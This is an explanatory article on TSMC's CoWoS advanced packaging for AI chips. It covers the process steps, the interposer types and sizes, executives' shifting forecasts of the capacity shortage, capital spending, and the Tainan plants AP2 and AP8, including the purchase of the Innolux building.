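# TSMC's advanced packaging in Tainan and the expansion of CoWoS for AI chips

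## How CoWoS packaging works and why AI accelerators need it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, has two advanced packaging sites in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. Advanced packaging joins several chips in one module with connections much finer than those of an ordinary circuit board. TSMC's main packaging process for artificial intelligence (AI) chips is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Nvidia and other designers of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, depend on this step. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit customers' growth, according to the transcript of the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

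### From wafer to package

A fab builds transistors and wiring on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across, to make many copies of the same circuit. A saw then cuts the wafer into individual copies, called dies. A bare die is fragile and its contacts are too small for a circuit board, so a packaging plant has to protect it, give it a path for heat, and spread its connections far enough apart for a computer maker to solder.

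For decades, each package held one die, and chip companies left much of the packaging to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor. Advanced packaging is closer to wafer making because it uses lithography and other fab techniques to wire several dies together in one package. It needs its own tools and clean rooms, so a chipmaker can have plenty of finished processor wafers and still be short of accelerators.

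AI accelerators combine several dies in one package mainly to give the processor fast access to memory. A language model consists of billions of numerical weights, far more than a processor die can store, and the processor has to fetch much of that data again for each fragment of text it generates. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic circuits have to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that connects to the processor through 1,024 data lines in the generations up to HBM3E, and 2,048 in HBM4. An ordinary circuit board cannot fit that many lines in so little space, so the stacks have to sit right beside the processor on a surface with much finer wiring.

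That surface is the interposer, a thin wiring layer between the chips and the substrate that carries signals from chip to chip. AnandTech's *3DFabric* explains that in a typical graphics processor (GPU) with HBM, different companies make the GPU die and the memory, and a third can supply the interposer. TSMC's *CoWoS* page lists a 2019 GPU with four HBM stacks and a memory bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second, enough to read 30 gigabytes of weights about 33 times a second.

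The second reason is size. A lithography machine exposes a wafer one rectangular field at a time, and the largest field, known as the reticle limit, measures 26 by 33 mm, or about 858 square millimetres. A designer who wants a larger processor has to split the circuit into several dies and connect them, which again requires an interposer. The industry also measures interposer size in reticles.

### The process step by step

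Hu, Liang and colleagues describe most of the sequence in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 conference paper from TSMC. With a silicon interposer, it runs roughly as follows.

1. **Make the interposer.** Fab tools form layers of copper wiring on a silicon wafer, along with vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias. TSMC can also build in deep trench capacitors, small stores of charge that steady the supply voltage. An early version made the first voltage dip 72% smaller than it was without them.
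2. **Bond the dies and the HBM.** Machines place the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer wafer and join them through microbumps, tiny solder contacts 30 to 60 micrometres apart. Only dies that have already passed their tests go on, because one bad die can ruin the whole module.
3. **Fill and mould.** A resin flows into the gap under the dies and hardens around the microbumps. A moulding compound then encapsulates the dies.
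4. **Thin the wafer.** Grinding removes silicon from the back of the interposer until the ends of the vias are exposed, and TSMC adds larger solder bumps there.
5. **Cut.** A saw divides the wafer into modules, each with one interposer and its chips.
6. **Mount on the substrate.** Each module goes onto a package substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the connections out further. A metal ring or lid stiffens the package, and a lid also helps to carry heat away.
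7. **Test.** A failure at this point is expensive, since the package already contains good processor dies and several stacks of HBM.

The first five steps are the "chip-on-wafer" part of CoWoS, and the sixth is the "on-substrate" part. A plant's capacity can be limited by a shortage of equipment for just one of these parts.

### Three kinds of interposer

TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ in what the interposer consists of.

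CoWoS-S, the original version, uses a single piece of silicon as its interposer. Its wiring is very fine, but it is hard to enlarge. An interposer bigger than one reticle needs stitching, in which the lithography machine exposes neighbouring fields with different masks and the wires have to line up at the boundary. Hu and colleagues describe a four-mask version that reached about 2,500 square millimetres. Exceeding that size slows production and makes alignment harder. A larger interposer is also more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin the whole piece. TSMC puts the limit of CoWoS-S at 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres, and recommends the other two versions for anything larger.

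CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with redistribution layers, which are copper traces in a polymer. These layers are relatively flexible, so they absorb some of the stress when the chips and the substrate heat up and expand by different amounts. The wiring is coarser than on silicon, with lines and gaps at least 2 micrometres wide.

CoWoS-L is a compromise between the two. Most of the interposer is moulding compound with redistribution layers, and small silicon bridges are embedded where neighbouring chips exchange the most data. The bridges have copper lines as narrow as 0.8 micrometres. TSMC can select good bridges before embedding them, so a defect wastes one small chip rather than a whole interposer. Hu and colleagues built a test version with a 43 by 58 mm interposer, three processor dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges. Its connections showed no significant change in resistance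 after 1,500 temperature cycles between −40°C and 125°C.

TSMC's product history lists Nvidia's Tesla GP100 (2016), from the Pascal generation, and GV100 (2017), from Volta. Both must have used silicon interposers, because CoWoS-R entered volume production only in 2023 and CoWoS-L in 2024. By the same inference, Ampere (2020) and Hopper (2022) used CoWoS-S.

Blackwell followed in 2024 with two processor dies, each close to the reticle limit. Its timing and size fit the 3.5-reticle CoWoS-L that TSMC brought into production that year. DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly gearing up for CoPoS mass production by 2029*, which relays Taiwanese press reports, also links CoWoS-L to Nvidia and AMD, and CoWoS-R to Broadcom. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, also combines two large dies with HBM, so it probably uses CoWoS-L too. But TSMC's list includes no Nvidia product after the GV100, and the assignments for Blackwell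 and Rubin are less certain than the earlier ones.

### Larger interposers, fewer per wafer

The largest CoWoS interposer now in production measures 5.5 reticles. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC expected to finish qualifying this size during 2026, and by April TSMC (2026) had announced that production had begun. In August Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, gave yields for it at an industry event. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports yields consistently above 98% across several AI customers' products and as high as 99% in some cases, slightly lower than its headline suggests. If these company figures, relayed by the trade press, are right, packaging defects now ruin at most about two packages in every hundred, and output is limited mainly by how many wafers TSMC can process.

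TSMC is developing a 9.5-reticle version. According to TechSpot, it would have a 7,885-square-millimetre interposer and a 120 by 150 mm substrate, slightly bigger than a CD case, with room for twelve HBM stacks. TSMC plans to start producing a 14-reticle version in 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, and to go beyond 14 reticles in 2029. That later version would hold 24 stacks, according to Focus Taiwan. In October 2026, Wei told analysts that the 9- and 14-reticle sizes were still in development (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

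This growth makes capacity figures harder to interpret. CoWoS capacity is usually measured in wafers processed per month, not finished accelerators, and the number of accelerators depends on how many interposers fit on each wafer. The limits below are calculated from geometry, not TSMC data, by dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer (about 70,700 square millimetres) by the area of the interposer (858 square millimetres per reticle).

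| Interposer size | Area of one interposer | Most per wafer, by area alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | about 2,830 mm² | about 25 |
| 5.5 reticles | about 4,720 mm² | about 15 |
| 14 reticles | about 12,010 mm² | 5 |

Hu and colleagues take a reticle to be about 830 square millimetres, which changes the last figure to 6 and leaves the others the same. The real numbers are lower in every row because rectangles leave gaps along the wafer's round edge, and the loss tends to be worse for large pieces. A square interposer of 14 reticles would be about 110 mm on a side, and only three would fit on the wafer.

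Wafer capacity can therefore grow much faster than the number of accelerators. Suppose a plant doubles its monthly wafers while its customers move from interposers of 3.3 reticles to 5.5. By area, one wafer holds 25 of the smaller packages and two wafers hold 30 of the larger ones, so the number of packages rises by 20%. Total computing power may rise much more, because the newer packages hold more silicon and memory. Anyone converting wafer capacity into accelerator numbers needs to state the interposer size they assume.

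### Panels instead of wafers

To reduce the wasted area, TSMC has proposed CoPoS, or chip-on-panel-on-substrate, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. Wei described it in October as a way to control future costs. TrendForce cites an industry estimate that about 57% of a wafer's area is usable, compared with about 87% for a panel of 600 by 600 mm.

TSMC's own panel is smaller, at 310 by 310 mm. TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced Packaging CapEx Projected to Grow 24% CAGR in 2025–27* (2026) cites a projection that the panel would raise the number of chips per carrier from four to between nine and twelve. The panel has only about 36% more area than a 300 mm wafer, so most of that increase would have to come from its shape. The benefit will depend heavily on the package dimensions that customers choose. Four 100 mm squares fit on the wafer and nine fit on the panel. At 110 mm, the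 size of a square 14-reticle interposer, the panel holds only four, because three in a row are too long for it.

Most reports, including TrendForce's, put mass production in 2028 or 2029. According to TrendForce, TSMC plans a small first line at its subsidiary VisEra in 2026 and low-volume trials in 2027. Large-scale production is expected in Chiayi, north of Tainan. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, quoted in ProPakistani's *TSMC's New Tech Could Improve Performance and Cut AI Chip Costs* (2026), expects production to start in the second half of 2028 and thinks the technology makes economic sense for packages larger than 9.5 reticles.

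These dates warrant caution for technical reasons. Larger substrates warp more, and supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce regard this as one of the biggest obstacles to mass production. DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) says the more advanced form, with glass interposers, is unlikely before 2030 because the technique for making vertical connections through glass is immature. TSMC does not expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for the largest AI processors, according to Shilov's *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (2026).

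## What TSMC and Nvidia said about the packaging shortage

Panels are still years away from volume production, so TSMC has had to meet AI demand by adding CoWoS lines. Since mid-2023 its executives have repeatedly told shareholders and analysts that they could not add lines fast enough. TSMC has mostly built as much capacity as they promised, but every forecast they made of when supply would catch up with demand has proved too early.

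### The first forecasts

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said at the annual shareholders' meeting on June 6, 2023 that ChatGPT had led to large packaging orders and that demand greatly exceeded capacity. According to the Taipei Times (2023), TSMC had made room for CoWoS at its plant in Longtan, in northern Taiwan, and was passing some of the work to outside packaging companies. Liu expected CoWoS capacity in 2023 to be double that of 2022.

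Six weeks later, Wei gave the first date for an end to the shortage. On the July 20 earnings call, he told analysts that TSMC had no trouble making enough processor wafers but could hardly meet all the demand for CoWoS. He expected the pressure to ease in 2024, probably towards the end of the year. When an analyst asked how much capacity TSMC was adding, Wei declined to give an exact number and said "roughly probably 2x". The transcript published by TSMC (2023) includes a correction, made after the call, that capacity would double from 2023 to 2024. Adding twice the existing capacity would have tripled it. TSMC has continued to give multiples and growth rates without wafer counts or a breakdown by plant.

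TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports that Liu attributed the shortage in September to a sudden tripling of demand for CoWoS. On that timeline, capacity would have caught up in early 2025, slightly later than Wei's estimate.

In October, Wei said TSMC was trying to more than double its capacity, but its suppliers could not keep up. He kept the target of doubling it by the end of 2024. According to AllMind AI's *TSM Q3 2023 Earnings Call*, he also expected total output to more than double from 2023 to 2024. Both can be true because capacity is a rate on a given date, while output is a total for the year. Output can grow faster than year-end capacity if a plant installs most of its new machines early in the year.

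Nvidia, a TSMC customer, described the same limit. On its August 2023 earnings call, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that Nvidia had qualified additional suppliers for steps such as CoWoS packaging and expected supply to increase every quarter through the following year. Companies seldom go to the trouble of qualifying another supplier for a step that is not holding them back, so Nvidia's decision supports TSMC's account better than another statement from TSMC would.

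### Doubling capacity and still falling short

On January 18, 2024, six months after the forecast of relief by the end of 2024, Wei told analysts that TSMC could not supply its customers with enough packaging and that the shortage would probably continue into 2025. Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* records him as saying that TSMC was doubling its output that year and would still fall short.

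By April he expected capacity to "probably more than double" in 2024, according to the transcript of the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). He said that would not be enough, even with help from OSATs. For 2025 he promised only that TSMC would try very hard.

TSMC's revenue forecasts help explain why its packaging capacity kept falling short of demand. In July 2023, processors for AI servers brought in about 6% of its revenue, and TSMC expected the share to reach the low teens within five years. By April 2024, it expected to reach that level that same year. A packaging plan based on the earlier forecast would have provided far too little capacity by the time the new machines were running.

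In July 2024, Wei expected supply to stay tight through 2025 and hoped it would meet demand in 2025 or 2026. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported from the same call that CoWoS capacity had more than doubled in a year and could double again. In October, according to TechPowerUp, TSMC planned to double capacity in both 2024 and 2025 and still expected demand to exceed it. TSMC was on track for the doubling Wei had promised in 2023, but the date when supply was expected to meet demand had moved back by a year or more.

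Nvidia gave its investors similar warnings. In May 2024, Kress said demand for Blackwell and for the H200, a Hopper processor with more memory, could exceed supply well into 2025. In November she expected Blackwell to remain short for several quarters of Nvidia's 2026 fiscal year, which began in late January 2025. She was describing the supply of finished products, so her statements do not show how much of the shortage came from packaging. Blackwell also had a design flaw that more packaging lines would not have fixed. In August 2024, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed one of the chip's lithography masks to raise the yield, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault.

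### The reports of cut orders

In mid-January 2025, analysts and Taiwanese media reported that Nvidia was cutting its orders for CoWoS-S. A drop in total orders would have been the first clear sign that the shortage was ending.

Both companies responded on January 16. On TSMC's earnings call, Wei dismissed the reports as rumours and said that orders were still increasing. Huang was in Taichung for the opening of a plant owned by the packaging company SPIL. He told reporters that Blackwell would mainly use CoWoS-L while Hopper stayed on CoWoS-S, and that existing CoWoS-S capacity would move to CoWoS-L. He said Nvidia's total capacity was growing. He put the industry's advanced packaging capacity at about four times its level less than two years earlier, which is roughly what two annual doublings at TSMC would produce.

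The reports and the replies can both be true. CoWoS-S orders would naturally fall as Nvidia changed products, and Huang practically conceded this in his explanation. But both men had an interest in denying a wider fall, because investors would have read it as a sign of weaker AI demand.

TSMC's revenue is better evidence of whether total orders were cut. TSMC said in January 2025 that advanced packaging made up a little over 8% of its 2024 revenue. The share for 2025 was slightly over 10%, according to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* reports that total revenue grew by 35.9% to $122 billion in 2025. Packaging revenue therefore rose by about two-thirds, from a little over $7 billion to a little over $12 billion. A large cut in total orders is hard to reconcile with that increase, but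 the figures include packaging for phones and other products, so they don't show what happened to CoWoS-S alone.

### What the growth rates add up to

TSMC also publishes its expansion plans as compound annual growth rates. In January 2024, Wei expected CoWoS and TSMC's chip-stacking processes to grow by more than 50% a year for at least the next few years. The company has since given three growth rates for CoWoS capacity. The multiples in the last column are calculated from those rates, assuming for the first row that TSMC was counting from 2023.

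| When stated | Growth per year | Period | Capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 60% | through 2026 | about 4.1 times 2023 |
| May 2025 | 80% | 2022 to 2026 | about 10.5 times 2022 |
| 2026 | 80% | 2022 to 2027 | about 19 times 2022 |

Growth of 80% a year means multiplying by 1.8 each year, which compounds to a factor of about 10.5 over four years and 18.9 over five.

The move from 60% to 80% a year overstates the change in TSMC's plans, because the 80% rate starts a year earlier and includes 2023, when capacity doubled. Measured from 2023, the May 2025 plan implies growth of 74% a year, to about 5.2 times the 2023 level by 2026. On this reading, TSMC had raised its plan for 2026 by somewhat more than a quarter in twelve months.

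TSMC's latest growth rate has the same percentage as the previous one but covers an extra year, which is a large commitment. If capacity doubled in 2023, 2024 and 2025, as TSMC's executives forecast, it ended 2025 at eight times the 2022 level. Reaching 19 times that level by 2027 would then take growth of about 54% a year. This is slower than doubling, but TSMC would add more capacity in those two years than it had in total at the end of 2025. These figures are rough because the executives sometimes said "more than double" and TSMC rounds its rates.

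TSMC's capacity growth figures are also plans, and the company revises them quickly. In July 2026 an analyst cited the growth rates for 2- and 3-nanometre wafer capacity that TSMC had shown at its symposium that year, and asked whether they still held. Wei replied that the numbers were now bigger, according to the transcript from AllMind AI, a financial data site. For CoWoS, one official wafer count for any year would be enough to convert the whole table into monthly output, but TSMC has not published one, so the counts in circulation are outside estimates.

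### Packaging in the capital budget

TSMC's total spending, which it reports every quarter, is a useful check on the capacity growth rates. Its budget combines advanced packaging with testing, mask making and "others", so the amounts below, calculated from the shares TSMC announced, are upper limits for packaging.

| Year | Total capital spending | Share for packaging, testing, masks and others | Amount |
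|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30–32 billion (budget) | about 10% | about $3 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion (spent) | 10–20% | about $4–8 billion |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (budget) | 10–20% | about $6–13 billion |

The 2024 budget comes from AllMind AI's *TSM Q2 2024 Earnings Call*, and the 2025 share comes from a text of the October 2025 call on Stock Alarm. The combined amount at least doubled in two years and may have quadrupled, but the range for 2026 is too wide to show whether packaging's own share rose or fell.

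A Goldman Sachs analyst suggested in July 2026 that TSMC report packaging separately. Wei answered that the company needs the freedom to move money between wafer fabs and packaging, depending on where the bottleneck is. He said some customers' products now needed more testers, which were also in short supply. This need for flexibility is a plausible reason for giving a wide range at the start of a year, but a weaker one for not publishing the split after TSMC has spent the money.

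### Packaging, memory or wafers

A shortage of processor dies, HBM or packaging capacity can delay accelerators, and the scarcest of the three has changed over time.

There is strong evidence that a shortage of packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2023. Wei said plainly that wafer supply was not the problem, and other information from TSMC is consistent with this. The company expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year because demand for most products other than AI chips was weak. As late as April 2024, most AI accelerators used 5- or 4-nanometre technology, a generation behind the newest phone chips, and TSMC was converting some of its 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre wafers. It would probably not have done that if it had been short of 5-nanometre wafers for its most valuable customers.

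High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may also have been in short supply in 2024. In May, SK hynix, Nvidia's main HBM supplier, said it had sold all its HBM for 2024 and almost all of its 2025 production. Micron had made a similar announcement in March. TSMC does not make HBM, so its executives' statements about CoWoS don't rule out a memory shortage at the same time. But a supplier can sell out a year ahead because customers sign contracts early, so these announcements don't show that packaging lines stood idle waiting for memory. Public statements can't settle whether packaging or HBM was the tighter limit in any particular quarter of 2024.

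By late 2025, wafers had become scarce as well. VectorShift's automated summary of TSMC's October earnings call lists both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, and TSMC gave no figure for 2026 CoWoS capacity. In November, Huang visited TSMC in Hsinchu and asked for more wafers, as Wei confirmed to reporters.

In January 2026, TSMC went further and named its own wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI. According to Statementdog, it was responding to a question about whether a lack of electricity would hold back data centre construction. TSMC said that the large cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that chips were scarcer. Because it was comparing chips with electricity, its answer is weak evidence that wafers had overtaken packaging as the limit.

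The most likely reason for the change is that AI chips had caught up with phone processors in manufacturing technology. Wei had said in 2024 that his customers were moving from 4-nanometre technology to 3 and then 2, which would put accelerators in competition with phone processors for the same fabs. In 2026, renewed demand for server CPUs added to the pressure. TSMC was building three more 3-nanometre fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and working with customers to divide the wafers between CPUs and accelerators.

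The July 2026 call gave the fullest list of shortages, covering packaging, testers, and 3-nanometre and newer wafers. Wei called the gap between supply and demand for those wafers "very big". An analyst had suggested that demand was 30% to 50% above supply, but Wei would not give a number. He declined to comment on memory.

Wei was answering a question about competition when he said on the same call that packaging was limiting customers' growth. TSMC's customers were showing interest in Intel's EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology that also uses small silicon bridges. Wei said he welcomed it, since TSMC earns most of its revenue from wafers and another packager could help its customers use more of them. This is a convenient way to describe losing business to a competitor, but it also makes commercial sense. It would make little sense unless some customers could get more wafers from TSMC than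 they could have packaged there, so packaging was still a real limit for them, even with wafers scarce. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported after the call that TSMC's OSAT partners were expanding too.

The real size of these gaps depends on whether customers need everything they order. In a shortage, customers have a reason to order more than they expect to use. Liu said in July 2023 that nobody could extrapolate from the "short-term frenzy" over AI. Three years later, Wei said he believed every customer's forecast individually, but that "all the truths together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of data centres under construction to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. It has not disclosed how far its estimate differs from the orders.

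Wei no longer gives a date for when supply will match demand. When a JPMorgan analyst asked him in July whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027, he replied that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then. He had said at the 2026 shareholders' meeting that chip supply would trail AI demand for several years, according to the news aggregator Coinlive. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was still short of all three.

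## The Tainan plants and the Innolux purchase in company records

TSMC has two separate packaging sites in Tainan. Advanced Backend Fab 2 (AP2) dates from 2018 or earlier. Advanced Backend Fab 8 (AP8) is a former display plant that TSMC bought in August 2024 from Innolux, a Taiwanese maker of flat panels. TSMC's annual reports list each plant's address, and press accounts of stock exchange filings give the terms of the Innolux purchase. The growth rates TSMC publishes cover all its packaging plants together.

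Reports often place these plants in the Southern Taiwan Science Park, but the state-run park has several sites, including Tainan, Chiayi and Kaohsiung. A report of a new TSMC packaging plant in the park may therefore refer to AP7, which is in Chiayi County.

### AP2, the older site

In its annual report for 2018, TSMC listed AP2 with the same address, telephone number and fax number as Fab 14A, one of its Tainan wafer fabs. By the report for 2022, AP2 had its own address and fax number.

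| Annual report | AP2 | AP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1-1 Nan-Ke North Road (same as Fab 14A) | not listed |
| 2022 | 1 Sanbaozhu Road | not listed |
| 2025 | 1 Sanbaozhu Road | 168 Fenghua, Xinshi District |

TSMC may have moved AP2 into a new building between 2018 and 2022, or it may have given part of an existing complex its own address. The lists include no explanation. The change came more than a year before the Innolux purchase and is unrelated to it.

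AP2 reportedly has three phases, the separate buildings or sections that a chipmaker equips and opens one at a time. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) names them as AP2A, AP2B and AP2C. The article counts 11 TSMC packaging facilities in Taiwan, including four in Tainan (the three AP2 phases and AP8). TSMC's own list for 2025 has only seven backend fabs because it lists each site once. The two counts agree if the phases of AP2 and of AP6, in Zhunan, are counted separately.

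Company records do not include AP2's output or how much of its space TSMC uses for CoWoS rather than other kinds of packaging. The closest thing to an official limit on its size is TSMC's (2023) statement, when it opened AP6 in June 2023, that AP6's clean room was larger than those of all its other advanced backend fabs combined. AP2 therefore had less clean-room space than AP6 at that time, but the comparison covers floor space, not wafer output, and TSMC may have added equipment since. Tainan has four of the 11 facilities, but this does not show its share of TSMC's packaging capacity.

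### How Innolux came to sell

The building that became AP8 was Innolux's Plant 4, which made liquid crystal displays (LCDs) on a 5.5-generation line. A line's generation number indicates the size of its glass sheets, and larger sheets yield more screens at a time. Smaller lines like this one struggled as competitors added lines for larger sheets. Innolux closed it at the end of 2023. The line had provided roughly 10% of the company's capacity and about 1% of the world's LCD panel capacity, by TrendForce's estimate.

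On July 30, 2024, Innolux's board authorised the chairman, Jim Hung, to handle the sale of Tainan Plant 4. The company wanted the money for its operations and future development. On the same day, it announced the end of eight straight quarters of losses. TrendForce's *Innolux Confirms Sale of Tainan Plant 4* (2024) cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that two companies were bidding, TSMC and the American memory maker Micron.

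Micron's bid is known only from a press report, but the company's next deal makes it more believable. On August 27, the display maker AUO agreed to sell Micron an idle plant in Tainan for NT$7.4 billion, according to the Taipei Times (2024). AUO had made colour filters for screens there until it closed the plant in 2023. Micron was therefore evidently looking for a disused display plant in the same city and month.

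TSMC signed its agreement with Innolux on August 15. The price was NT$17.14 billion, or about US$531 million, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to buy plant, equipment from Innolux for over NT$17 billion* (2024). Other dollar figures, up to US$539 million, come from converting the same price at different exchange rates.

Two days before the signing, Taiwanese media expected a higher price of about NT$20 billion. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Invests 850 Billion KRW to Acquire Innolux Factory Under Foxconn* relayed their claim that TSMC had won by offering more than 20% above the minimum. If the final price was also more than 20% above the minimum, the minimum was below about NT$14.3 billion.

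The only minimum price the board was reported to have set was the plant's book value, which is its value in Innolux's accounts after depreciation. Focus Taiwan reported that Innolux expected a profit of about NT$14.7 billion on the sale, which implies a book value of no more than about NT$2.4 billion. A bid 20% above that would have been under NT$3 billion, so Innolux must have based its minimum mainly on outside valuations and market prices, which the board had also told the chairman to consider. TSMC paid about seven times the book value, probably because it and at least one other chipmaker could use a finished factory in Tainan.

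### Two figures for the floor area

Reports of the sale give two very different sizes for the building. DIGITIMES gives 317,444.93 square metres, and Evertiq's *TSMC acquires Innolux's 5.5G factory in Tainan* attributes the same area, without the decimals, to TSMC's regulatory filing. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, puts the total area at more than 96,000 square metres.

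The smaller number is almost certainly a mistake in units. Taiwanese property reports often use the ping, which is about 3.306 square metres. Dividing the area in the filing by 3.306 gives just over 96,000 ping. Someone probably copied the number but changed the unit.

The mistake affects price comparisons. TSMC paid about NT$54,000 per square metre based on the area in the filing, but the smaller area would put the price at nearly NT$180,000. In March 2026, Innolux agreed to sell a smaller Tainan plant of 34,300 square metres to the packaging company ChipMOS for NT$880 million, or about NT$26,000 per square metre, according to the Taipei Times (2026). TSMC paid roughly double that rate, which is plausible for a larger plant sold with its facilities. The smaller area would imply that TSMC paid about seven times the ChipMOS rate, which would be hard to explain.

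Even the correct figure can't be converted into packaging capacity, because it is the floor area of the whole building, and plants use much of their floor for utilities, storage and offices rather than clean rooms.

### The stated purpose

TSMC told the stock exchange that it would use the plant for future operations. The Taipei Times noted that the company did not say whether it would expand CoWoS there or build a factory for panel-level packaging. Other accounts of the filing give the purpose as "operations and production" or "day-to-day operations". None of these descriptions commits TSMC to packaging. Before the signing, some reports suggested that TSMC might also use the site to develop and make chips more advanced than its 3-nanometre technology.

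The filing is evidence only of the price, the area and what TSMC bought. Analysts and the trade press made the link to CoWoS, with good reason, since TSMC was struggling to add CoWoS capacity fast enough.

Later reports identify the building as AP8. In September 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024) relayed a China Times report that the former Innolux plant was designated AP8 and would provide CoWoS capacity. TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025) covered the plant's inauguration on April 2, 2025 and also reported that TSMC had bought it from Innolux.

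### Speculation about panel-level packaging

Because Innolux made display panels, many people expected TSMC to use the plant for panel-level packaging. Innolux had already converted an older 3.5-generation line in Tainan to fan-out panel-level packaging, a version in which the wiring extends beyond the edges of each chip. It planned to start with relatively simple products, such as power management and radio chips, and expected significant revenue from them in the first quarter of 2025. Its president, James Yang, said in August 2024 that the company wanted to work with major foundries on more advanced packaging for AI.

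TSMC was developing panel-level packaging too. Analysts quoted by Focus Taiwan did not rule out a partnership, and industry sources told them that research staff from TSMC and Innolux had met. This is weak evidence of a joint project, since companies negotiating over a factory have other reasons to talk. TSMC also preferred to keep the whole process in-house at first, according to the Taiwanese financial site MoneyDJ, cited in TrendForce's *Innolux’s 4th Plant in Tainan Reportedly to be Secured by TSMC* (2024).

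The building was of little use to TSMC for panel packaging. Innolux's packaging line was in a different plant that was not part of the sale. A 5.5-generation display line handles glass sheets of about 1.3 by 1.5 metres, far larger than the 310 mm panels that TSMC later chose. TSMC reportedly planned to remove the display equipment anyway, and it now reportedly plans to put its panel lines at VisEra and in Chiayi, not in Tainan.

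### Why TSMC bought a finished building

TSMC has not publicly explained in detail why it bought an old plant instead of building a new one. The trade press usually says it did so to save time. TSMC had chosen Chiayi as a major centre for CoWoS, with six phases planned, but work on the first plant there, P1, stopped after workers found possible archaeological remains. TSMC then gave priority to the second plant, P2. MoneyDJ reported that TSMC was looking for other sites because P2 might still not be ready soon enough for customers.

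Later events at Chiayi support this explanation. In January 2026, TrendForce relayed reports that TSMC had begun installing equipment at P2 in the second half of 2025 and would not start mass production at P1 until 2027. TSMC had inaugurated AP8 in Tainan before equipment started to arrive at P2. AP8 may not have been in full production by then, but TSMC had a building where it could install equipment.

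Location was another attraction. The Innolux plant is about five minutes' drive from a TSMC plant, according to The Asia Business Daily. Liberty Times, citing sources at the park, put TSMC's original plant in the northwest of the park and the Innolux building in the southwest. Tainan also has Fab 18, where TSMC makes a large share of its 5- and 3-nanometre wafers, the kind that AI processors use. Wafers are small and easy to transport, so a short drive probably matters more for sharing engineers and support services than for moving wafers.

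Buying an existing building doesn't always save time. TSMC had earlier bought a plant from HannStar, another display maker, and demolished it because panel plants and wafer fabs need different layouts. It turned another purchase, a former E-Ton Solar Tech plant in the park, into an automated warehouse. The Innolux building was probably easier to reuse because packaging involves features measured in micrometres, while the newest wafer fabs work at nanometre scale and need buildings that meet stricter requirements.

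Packaging companies have kept buying Innolux's plants. ChipMOS bought one in March 2026, saying it needed the space to meet demand for memory and AI-related chips. Two weeks later, Innolux announced that it was selling its Fab 2 to SPIL, a packaging subsidiary of ASE. Innolux expected a gain of about NT$5.8 billion (Kuo, 2026, *Innolux sells Fab 2 to SPIL*). These later sales suggest that TSMC was not unusual in preferring an existing building while packaging capacity was short.

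### AP8 in the 2025 annual report

TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists Advanced Backend Fab 8 at 168 Fenghua, in Tainan's Xinshi District. The entry does not mention Innolux, but its location fits the press reports, because the park's Tainan site extends into Xinshi. AP2 has a separate entry with a different address and postcode, so the Innolux building is not a fourth phase of AP2. TSMC uses "Advanced Backend Fab" for its packaging and testing plants, so the name shows that it assigned the site to this work, which the 2024 filing had left open.

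In the chapter on manufacturing, TSMC wrote that it was expanding advanced packaging capacity "in Chiayi and Tainan", but it did not name the plants. The Tainan expansion is most likely at AP8, because a DIGITIMES report relayed by Tom's Hardware lists AP5, AP6, AP7 and AP8 as the sites TSMC is expanding and omits AP2. TSMC also reported that its wafer fabs could process more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025, but it gave no comparable capacity figure for AP2 or AP8.

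## Reported output at Tainan and across TSMC's packaging plants

The trade press often publishes the wafer counts missing from TSMC's annual reports. Most come from equipment suppliers, who see part of TSMC's plans early. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports that in early 2026 TSMC gave its suppliers a forecast of the equipment it would need in 2027, and that the forecast had grown sharply. A supplier that knows how many machines TSMC wants can estimate how many wafers they will process. Suppliers and analysts pass such estimates to Taiwanese newspapers, and English-language sites repeat them.

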